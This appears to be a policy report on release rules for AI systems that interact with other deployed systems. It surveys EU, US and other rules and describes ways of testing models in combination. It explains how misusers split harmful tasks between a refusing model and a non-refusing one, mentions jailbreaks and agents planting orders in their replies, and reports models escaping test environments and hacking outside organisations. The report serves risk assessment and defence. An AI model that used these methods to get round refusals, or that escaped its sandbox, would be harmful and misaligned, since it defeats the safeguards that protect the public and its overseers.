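# Release rules for AI systems that interact with other deployed AI systems

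## What a release decision settles and how released AI systems affect one another

A release rule is any law, standard or company policy that governs whether, and on what terms, a developer may make a model or system available outside the company. Such rules mostly cover one model at a time. The developer tests the new model for dangerous abilities, checks that it refuses harmful requests, and decides whether to release it based on the results. But the people who receive the model already have others. They use several models on one task, some train new models on the outputs of old ones, and agents working for different owners can now interact directly. The safety of a release therefore depends partly on those other systems, which the developer does not control and may never have tested.

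A developer releases an AI system when it lets anyone outside the company use it, whether ten vetted testers or the general public. Heavy use inside the company does not count as a release, though it may carry its own risks.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training produces. The weights turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Under the European Union's AI Act, according to a European Commission FAQ, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of the model GPT-5 and the system ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. Filters that block harmful requests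 or answers are also part of the system, so two companies can offer the same model with quite different protection.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "compound AI systems" for combinations of at least one model with other components, and notes that they can perform tasks the base model cannot. Any test of a model uses particular instructions and tools, so the result may not hold for a system that a customer later builds with the same model.

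An agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as opening web pages, running code or writing to other systems. Developers give it tools, a memory and software called scaffolding, which lets the model plan and act over many steps with little supervision. The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. The European Commission considers them covered by the existing definitions of model and system, but describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. For a release rule, the distinguishing feature of an agent is its ability to contact other systems without a person relaying the message.

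### How much access a release gives

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release in place of the usual choice between open and closed: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an application programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. The levels are drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. An API lets other people's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. Staged release is more of a timetable than a level. OpenAI followed one in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms during that time.

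The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a newer version of the ladder. It leaves out staging and adds a separate rung for fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on new examples. The table below follows that version but merges its last two rungs, which differ only in licence terms.

| Access level | What outsiders can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they rely on what the developer publishes | There is no access to withdraw |
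| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Yes |
| API | Send requests from their own software and build products on the model | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further for their own needs | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and copy the model | No |
| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained the model, and try to reproduce it | No |

For a rule-maker, the line between API and download matters most. With the release types above that line in the table, the provider can identify users, limit how much they ask for, block them, repair the model or switch it off, but it can do none of this with the types below. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that set downloadable models apart, including that the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use.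 Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy.

A developer can reverse a staged release only while the model's weights remain private. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Tse and colleagues describe a more orderly release, that of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese developer Z.AI, whose staff helped to write the framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners try the model, then widened access and added an API. It released the weights last, so it could have stopped at any earlier step.

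Even after a full withdrawal, a provider does not get back the text and code that a customer has already collected, or any model trained on them.

The ladder also leaves out much of what determines who can use a model in practice. In early 2025 anybody could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed version took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 were on the same rung but ran on a personal computer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to distinguish release (whether a model is available) from access (whether people can do anything with it), and divides access along three axes.

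Resourcing is the cost of the hardware, hosting and use. It keeps out both laboratories and criminals who can't afford it. Technical usability is whether people have the skill to run the model, or an interface that makes that skill unnecessary. A good interface can help doctors and teachers who have never written code, but it can also help a teenager make a fake nude of a classmate, as apps built on image models have shown. Utility is whether the model is useful to a particular group, which depends on factors such as the languages it handles, the length of text it accepts and the quality of its documentation.

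Solaiman and colleagues treat release as the initial conditions from which access develops. All three axes of access can change after the developer has made its decision, whether because chips get cheaper, a third party builds an app, or another company releases a system. Suppose a new coding agent can install and configure an older open-weight model for someone who could not have done it alone. The older model has become more usable even though its weights have not changed.

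### Four routes from one release to another

That agent is a mild example of how one released system can change the risk of another. This can happen in at least four ways.

A person can combine released AI systems to do something that no single one of them would do alone. A student, for example, can ask one chatbot for an essay and run the result through a rewriting tool so that the teacher's detection software misses it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that the same method works for harmful tasks. The user splits the task into parts, giving the hard but innocent-looking ones to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but plainly harmful ones to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. In the paper's experiments, such pairs produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much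 higher rates than either model alone. Better refusal training does not obviously help, because the capable model need never produce a malicious output. The models tested are now old and the success rates will have changed, but the method requires only that one model be more capable and the other more willing to comply with harmful requests.

A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. A small firm might collect a few thousand good answers from a leading model and use them to train a cheaper one to handle customer complaints. This is common and often legitimate. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples, and although distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing models, it can spread their abilities quickly, even when those models are closed. In *Detecting and preventing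 distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. This is a competitor's account, and Lichtenberg (2026), who covered it for Fortune, placed it within a long dispute over where fraud ends and industry practice begins. For a release rule, the question of ownership matters less than the possible loss of safeguards. Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private and offers access only through an API, others can train a student model on its outputs, and the student may gain the original model's abilities without its refusals or the filters around it.

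AI agents can deal with each other directly, with no person in between. Suppose a shopper's agent is told to find the cheapest washing machine, and the shop's agent is told to protect the margin. Each may have behaved well in tests with human customers. Together, they might trade offers all night, or the shop's agent might slip a line into its reply that the shopper's agent treats as an order. The evidence on such interactions is much thinner than the evidence on combination. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which covers research up to December 2025, warns that risks may arise unpredictably when widely deployed systems interact, but it describes these risks only in general terms and lists such interactions among the areas where evidence is sparse.

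Finally, many services can depend on the same model and fail together. For example, if a pharmacy's refill line, a bank's help desk and a town's parking office all run on one model, an update that makes it misread dates could cause all three to give people wrong deadlines on the same morning, even though they have never exchanged a message. Tse and colleagues write that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, one flaw produces correlated failures that can cascade. They add that a company hosting a closed model can repair it for everyone at once, while a repair to an open model helps only those who install it. However, the company hosting a closed model can also break every service that depends on it with a single faulty update.

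None of these routes requires the new model's weights to be public. A model available only through an API can still be combined with another model, supply training data, run agents that interact with other agents, and underlie many services. A more restricted release closes none of these routes, but it gives the developer more ways to respond, which is valuable.

### The case of N, F and W

A hypothetical case shows what goes wrong when a regulator looks at one model at a time. A developer is about to release N, a model that can act as an agent. Two other companies' models are already available. F is a capable closed model that refuses harmful requests, and W is a weaker open-weight model that does not. W's developer may never have trained it to refuse, or someone may have removed the refusals and posted the altered copy. Tse and colleagues point out that only one skilled team has to do this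 before ordinary users can download the result.

A fraudster wants to send small firms false invoices in the name of their real suppliers. He asks F to work out from public records which firms buy from whom, which looks like market research. W writes the deceptive letters. N then gets a mailbox, the finished letters and what looks to it like a bookkeeping task: to send the letters, answer queries politely and keep a list of who has paid.

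Suppose a regulator tests each model by having it attempt the whole fraud 100 times, and passes any model that succeeds fewer than five times. All the figures here are illustrative. F never succeeds, because it refuses as soon as the purpose is clear. W will try anything but does the research badly, so it succeeds three times. N succeeds twice. All three models pass, but when they split the work the way the fraudster divides it, together they succeed 40 times in 100.

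If every success does the same damage, the separate results add up to 5 and the combination produces 40. The difference of 35 is the interaction risk: the part of the harm from several systems together that exceeds the sum of what each would cause alone. No test of a single model can find it, however careful the tester, because it is not there to find until the models work together. And nobody in the story has broken a rule except the fraudster. F's developer had no N to test against, W's cannot recall W, and N's met the standard. (How much of the 40 to charge to N, given that F and W were already out, is the question of marginal risk, the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it.)

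Open models such as W do not stay weak for long. The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the lag as several months. On one test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of its best closed model. Once W can do F's share of the fraud, the fraudster no longer needs F. A test of W alone would then reveal the danger, but by that point nobody can recall W. Meanwhile, each new closed model that is well ahead of the open ones reopens the gap and gives fraudsters a reason to combine the two kinds again.

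### Two pulls on any rule

Solaiman described a tension between sharing power more widely and limiting harm as central to every release decision. Keeping N closed would be easy, but it would forgo the benefits of openness, and so would opening it too little. A researcher cannot examine a model's inner workings through a chat window, and a clinic that may not send patient records off its premises cannot process them through an external API. Openness wide enough to serve both may also serve a fraudster, because the model then runs where its developer can neither watch nor interfere.

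*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course between open and closed release, with tiers in which wider access to a model depends on demonstrated safety and an assessment of risk in context. This is a better starting point than arguing for one or the other, but much depends on how the developer demonstrates safety, since N, F and W had each demonstrated it separately.

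## What current rules say about other AI systems

The European Union has the most detailed instructions on how a developer should demonstrate safety. They are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The chapter covers only models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most advanced models, whose harms could spread across the European market. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code as one way to comply with the Act, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

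The chapter requires signatories to consider other AI systems when they look for risks, but it is much less clear whether they have to test their models with any of those systems.

### What the EU Code requires

The chapter uses "Signatories will" for duties and "such as", "e.g." and "examples" for suggestions. The table separates duties from suggestions in the clauses that concern other AI systems.

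| Clause | What a signatory must do | What is only an example or a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1 with Appendix 1.3 | Identify the model's systemic risks and analyse their characteristics | Collusion, conflict and other interactions between AI systems as potential sources of risk |
| Measure 3.1 | Gather relevant information that is not tied to its own model | A market analysis of what other models can do |
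| Appendix 3.2 | Match the skills of likely misusers and the model's expected use | Equivalent tools and scaffolding as a way to match that use |
| Measure 5.1 | Adopt safety measures that suit the release strategy | Staged access; identification, protocols and incident tools for agents |

Appendix 1.3.2 lists tendencies of the model, such as "colluding" with other AI systems and mis-coordination or conflict with them. For example, two shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high together, or two delivery agents might keep cancelling each other's bookings for the same loading bay. Appendix 1.3.3 lists features of the model's surroundings, such as access to tools (including other AI models), the release strategy, and interactions with other AI models or systems.

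The appendix calls these potential sources of risk, so a signatory need not conclude that any of them is a danger. But a signatory would struggle to justify never considering them, because the chapter's recitals commit signatories to reading every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

The definition of systemic risk is a bigger obstacle. Signatories must always examine four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Interaction between systems enters the assessment only as a possible cause of one of these four, or of a further risk that the developer identifies. Any further risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. False invoices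 to small firms would probably not qualify, even if N, F and W together produced many of them. If a criminal split up an attack on a power company in the same way, it would count as a large-scale cyberattack, and N's developer would have to assess that risk.

For each risk it identifies, the developer must write scenarios describing how the harm could happen. It could write one in which the attacker gets a plan from F and malicious code from W. But the chapter requires only "appropriate" scenarios and doesn't specify how many there must be or how detailed.

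Measure 3.1 is loose in the same way. A market analysis is one of eight suggested methods for gathering information, and the capabilities of other models are only an example of what such an analysis might cover. A developer could read papers and interview experts without ever trying F or W. If it does learn that W writes attack code on request, however, it can't ignore the finding, because Measures 3.2 and 3.3 require this information to inform both the design of its tests and its model of the risk. (The chapter also uses other models as yardsticks, through its "safe reference model" and an exemption from security duties, but those provisions concern marginal risk.)

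Of these clauses, only Measure 5.1 concerns what agents might disclose to each other. Its examples of safety measures include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Since these are only examples, N's developer could release an agent with no identifier and still comply, provided other measures kept the risk acceptable. Measure 4.2 forbids the release if the risk remains unacceptable.

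### Whether a signatory must test several systems together

Appendix 3 sets the standard for the full evaluations that a signatory must run before release. It does not expressly require the signatory to run its model alongside another company's model or agent.

Appendix 3.2 comes closest to addressing other AI systems. It covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, so that a low score reflects a real limit rather than inadequate testing. Signatories must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model in the signatories' written scenarios. Their elicitation must also match the model's expected use, taking into account the AI systems they plan to build it into and those that already contain similar models.

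One can argue from these rules that developers must test models in combination. Suppose the developer of model N has written a scenario in which the attacker also uses model W. Another model counts as a tool under Appendix 1.3.3, and the European Commission's glossary defines elicitation broadly enough to cover a model's effects as well as its capabilities. A test of N without W would then give N less help than the attacker would, so it would not meet the standard.

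The argument is weaker when a person carries the results from one model to the next, as in the misuse that Jones and colleagues demonstrated. In that case N does not call W, and W's existence does not make N any better at its own share of the work. The tester could copy every instruction the attacker gives N, score N's part as harmless bookkeeping, and miss the harm that the parts do together. The argument is weaker still for contact with strangers' agents, because the clause on expected use refers to systems that contain the model, and N is not part of the shop's agent it meets online.

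Two other provisions help a little. Signatories must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, and simulations are among the suggested methods. They must also ensure external validity, meaning that test results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer that expects customers to deploy its agent among thousands of others will find it hard to claim external validity if it has tested the agent only in isolation.

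So the duty is fairly firm where the developer itself plans to connect N to another model, and arguable where a misuser connects them. It is nearly absent where agents interact by chance. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, could clarify all this without amending the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter according to the Office's guidance.

### Models outside the Code, and the open-source exemption

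The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement accompanying the chapter, the experts who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

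That makes sense if the danger comes from what the strongest models can do alone, but W may be well below the threshold. Each time the Commission raises the threshold to keep up with the frontier, more models like W will fall below it. The developers of N and F could still assess the combination from their side, but neither W's developer nor somebody who removes W's refusals and posts the result would have a duty under the chapter to do so.

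W's developer does have some duties under the AI Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

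The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so if N is above the threshold, publishing its weights would not exempt its developer from the obligations the Code covers. Making the weights downloadable would also not be enough if the licence permits only research use or, under the Act's recitals, if the provider charges for the model. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems ends when someone markets the system for a high-risk use, or when the system falls under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

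The exemption has a limited effect on combinations. None of the four duties in Article 53 requires testing for dangerous abilities, so W's developer would not have to do such testing even without the exemption. The missing documents are also a smaller loss for an open model than for a closed one, because N's developer can download W and try it. F may be much harder to test with, even though its developer must produce all the documents.

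### The United States order and its unpublished framework

American federal policy relies on cooperation with the strongest developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directed several agencies to design a voluntary programme for examining models before release and to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence.

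The order's text does not distinguish open models from closed ones or mention combinations of models, and its threshold depends on a model's own cyber abilities. It would therefore not cover models that are dangerous only in combination, unless the secret benchmarks happen to test combinations. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the order was meant for models with a marked jump in cyber capabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not for incremental versions of existing ones. But a small improvement in one model may be enough to make a combination dangerous. For example, if N is only slightly better than its predecessor at answering queries from suspicious bookkeepers, that might make the invoice fraud profitable.

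The order mentions agents only as tools for crime. The Attorney General is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. This applies to the person who combines the models, regardless of which models he picks. The invoice fraudster doesn't break into a computer, so the priority would not cover him, but ordinary fraud law still would.

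The administration finished the testing framework by early August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on a White House meeting with industry on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. This helps somewhat, since an early version may behave differently from the product that other systems will interact with.

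The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* confirmed that the exclusion extends to Chinese open-weight models. A voluntary American programme was always ill-suited to them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework as built on cooperation with developers, "not labs from adversarial nations". However, American companies also publish weights, and excluding their models was a choice.

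Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. A Russian article on the same plan, *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), puts the threshold at the level of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. Nothing public suggests that the administration has since adopted the plan.

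Even if it does, W would not be covered, because the extension would apply only to open models at the frontier. The extension would still be worth having, since such a model could do both F's part of the work and W's.

Rule-makers in other countries can learn little from the American tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results, or even disclose which companies had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive volunteered that his company had submitted its model Astra. The government's findings would help someone testing a new agent alongside Astra a good deal, but that tester has no right to see them.

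### The September accord

In September 2026 the US administration and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI) signed a voluntary accord on the companies' internal controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also promised to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways".

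That promise is the closest federal policy comes to a rule on how an AI system should behave toward other people's systems. It came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during the summer that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Such controls would plainly cover an agent that breaks into another company's server. They would be harder to apply to an agent that sends a misleading offer through a shop's public ordering page, because the agent is allowed to use the page and only its message is harmful.

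The milestones announced in December don't address combinations of AI systems or distinguish between open and closed models. They have one advantage over the testing framework, which is that an auditor stays involved after the release, when the other relevant systems may have changed.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

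The act mentions combination with other software twice, in its definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk. Deployment covers making a model available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which is broad enough to include releasing open weights. Catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion protects a developer whose model only corrected the spelling in an attacker's notes. It also lets the developers of N, F and W each argue that the other two models were responsible. The act provides no method for dividing the harm among them and does not require them to test for it beforehand.

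New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally went further. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 called for a testing procedure that considered whether someone could combine a frontier model with other software, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. These are two ways one release can affect another. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's and appear to have replaced this wording. The original wording is still a useful precedent for drafters because it made combination part of the testing procedure, while California's act mentions it only in the definitions.

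### Singapore, China and American standards for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for organisations that use agents. It recommends that they test agents together as well as individually, and give each agent an identity that can be traced to someone responsible. A bank that runs one agent to read loan applications and another to check them could easily follow this advice, but it would find it harder to test them with an applicant's own agent, which it has never seen. The framework also applies only after release, so the bank may discover a problem that the model's developer could have found months earlier.

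China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, regulate services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures apply to services, not to the publication of weights, so they cover an open model when a company builds a public service on it. They contain no provision on combining models or on contact between agents.

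In the United States, the most relevant work is under way at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026 its AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research into their security and identity. A shop could use such a standard to check which company is responsible for an agent that places an order. The initiative creates no duty for anyone releasing a model, though a legislator or a large customer could later require compliance with a finished standard.

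The centre is in a weak position to finish one. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had begun reporting informally to the White House. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

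### What each rule reaches

| Rule | Open weights | Combinations | Contact between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Yes, for models with systemic risk | As a potential source of risk; a duty to test is arguable | As a potential source of risk; identifiers and protocols are examples |
| EU AI Act, duties for other general-purpose models | Yes, but open-source models are exempt from two of the four duties | No | No |
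| US order of June 2026 (voluntary testing) | The text does not exclude them | No | Only the criminal use of agents |
| US framework of August 2026 (voluntary, unpublished) | No, according to press reports | Not public | Not public |
| US accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | No separate milestone | No milestone | Partly, through controls on unexpected access to systems |
| California's frontier act | Yes, above the compute threshold | In its definitions; no duty to test | No |
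| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, above the compute threshold | In the bill of 2025; apparently not as amended | No |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (voluntary) | Indirectly, when an organisation builds an agent on them | Yes, among an organisation's own agents | Partly, through joint testing and agent identity |
| China's Interim Measures of 2023 | Only as part of a public service | No | No |
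| NIST's agent standards work (voluntary, unfinished) | No release duty | No | Yes, through work on identity, security and protocols |

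## Testing a new model in combination with models already released

None of these rules sets out a method for testing combinations of models, so a developer who wants to run such a test must take a method from research. The 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues, which produced the first systematic evidence on the misuse of combinations, are still a good starting point.

### What the experiments found

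The researchers paired three closed models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from weakest to strongest) with five weaker open-weight models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral. The main experiment had 300 tasks, each asking for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the results. An attempt counted as a success if the program did what the task asked and contained the flaw.

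Each model first worked alone, once in a single attempt and once with the task split into steps. Then each open model worked with each closed one. The table gives each open model's better solo result and its result with Opus, which never succeeded alone.

| Open model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
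| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Anyone who had seen only the results of testing Llama 2 70B and Opus separately would have cleared both for release. Opus failed because it refused every request. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the direct requests but only 3% once the task was split, and it still succeeded just 3.3% of the time, so it failed mostly from lack of skill.

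The experiment has three weaknesses. GPT-4 judged the 12,000 outputs because security experts would have cost too much. The tasks were synthetic and, as the researchers acknowledge, somewhat less varied than tasks written by people. The researchers also made only weak attempts to jailbreak the closed models (get round their refusals directly), so an attacker with Opus alone might have done as well as the pair. A separate experiment with explicit images partly addresses the first weakness, because the researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing how each was made. For unusual scenes, the success rate rose from at most 2% for either model alone to 30% for the pair.

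*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) provided the missing comparison with jailbreaks a year later, using 50 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The researchers kept a question only if weak open models usually got it wrong, a well-guarded model refused it, and several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates met these criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly and 18.7% under the best of four jailbreaks. Paired with a small open model that did little better than guessing on its own, it reached 50.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65% right when asked directly, 89% with jailbreaks and only 82% with pairing. Pairing seems to help attackers most against the models with the best refusals. Because the researchers excluded questions the weak models could answer, the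 results show how much pairing can add but not how often it does.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several models. One case was an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, so it can't tell how much the other models contributed.

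People can also combine models by training one on another's outputs. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* reports that open models closed about 40% of the capability gap with an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field after training on answers that other models' safeguards allowed.

### Whether pairing matters less as open models improve

Llama 2 70B gained 39 points from working with Opus, Mistral 7B gained 25 and Mixtral gained 6. Mistral 7B and Mixtral were almost equally good alone, so something other than solo performance must explain most of the difference between their gains. The two smaller Llamas had the most room to improve but gained little, partly because they refused more often. Mixtral's 6-point gain may be due to chance, since its standard error is nearly 4 points if we treat the two runs as independent.

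More plausibly, an open model must be good enough to use another model's help, and the gain from pairing shrinks again once it no longer needs any. Results from five old models can't settle this. Jones and colleagues expected misuse of combinations to grow as both kinds of model improve. They may still be right, because a pair's success rate can keep rising while a smaller share of that success depends on pairing.

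Two of the models that had to agree on each answer to the biology questions, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, have open weights. Anyone with the hardware to run them could have answered the questions without GPT-5, so the large gain was for someone limited to a small model.

How long a closed partner remains useful depends on how far open models lag. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. In May, it had found an average lag of four months across all capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a longer lag on a longer task. On short exercises, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, but on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it only matched one that was nearly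 seven months older.

On these figures, a new closed model can add something to a combination for roughly half a year, possibly longer after a big jump in capability. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were far ahead of their predecessors. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, still performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

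Combinations would still be worth testing even if the lag vanished. Brown and colleagues point out that a company may run a model much faster than an attacker can run the same weights at home, or connect it to tools and data that the attacker doesn't have. For example, W might one day write as well as N but still have no access to a mailbox. Two models that are equally capable overall may also be good at different things.

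### Choosing the reference set

Suppose 20 models are already out. A new model can be combined with any one of them, making 20 pairs, or with any two, making 190 triples. If each combination attempts 300 tasks, as in the 2024 experiment, the pairs produce 6,000 outputs and the triples 57,000. An expert who takes ten minutes to review each output (an illustrative figure) would spend 1,000 hours on the pairs and 9,500 on the triples.

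Twenty is also far too low. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have trained numerous open-weight models specifically to do harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards, and each of these is a possible partner. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts the number of models, their technical variety and the constant arrival of new ones among the obstacles to testing them all. A developer therefore needs a reference set, a short list of named systems with which it must test the new model. (Who should maintain the list is a policy choice.)

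The list should contain models whose strengths complement those of the new one. The most popular models, or those at the top of a general ranking, may all be good at the same things and refuse the same requests, so it is better to start from a written scenario of harm, such as the EU Code already requires. The tester divides the scenario into parts and checks which available model does each part best without refusing it. With three parts and 21 models, this takes 63 small tests and leaves only a few combinations to run in full. For the invoice fraud, F might be best at the research, W at the letters and N at the correspondence.

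The obvious partner for a model like N, which refuses harmful requests, is a capable model that doesn't refuse them. This is usually the strongest open-weight model, in a version with the refusals removed. For its own tests, AISI chose open models that were candidates to lead in cyber capability when they were released, and a developer could choose this model for its list in the same way.

Price should also affect which released models are tested with the new one. At list prices, a long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but a criminal may still prefer it because seventy attempts cost about as much as one with Opus 4.6. The scenario may also call for a specialist model, or for a system with tools or information that the new model lacks.

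Solo scores don't reliably show whether a model belongs on the list of partners. Mistral 7B and Mixtral scored one point apart alone but 18 points apart when combined with Opus. It is therefore worth adding a few partners at random. If one of them does better than the partners the tester chose, something was wrong with the tester's choice.

If F is a closed model, N's developer will probably need permission from F's developer, or the help of a public institute that has permission, before it can test the two together. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out closed models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

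### Running the comparison

The test has three kinds of run. First, each model attempts the whole task alone. Then each model attempts the task alone again, but split into steps. Finally, the models divide the steps between them.

Testers can easily leave out the middle run, and they may then credit the combination with a gain that came from splitting the task. A small example comes from another of the 2024 experiments, in which Jones and colleagues had models write tweets meant to turn a simulated reader against a politician. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time when it wrote the tweet in one step, 68.0% when it worked in several steps, and 71.7% when Opus helped. Opus therefore added only 3.7 of the 24.4 percentage points gained. When the same tweets had to work on two readers at once, the success rates were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, in the same order, so splitting the task and adding Opus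 each contributed about half of the gain.

Splitting doesn't always help. In the insecure-code tasks, it lowered Mistral 7B's score from 24.3% to 17.0%. A fair comparison uses the better of a model's two solo results, since an attacker would use whichever worked.

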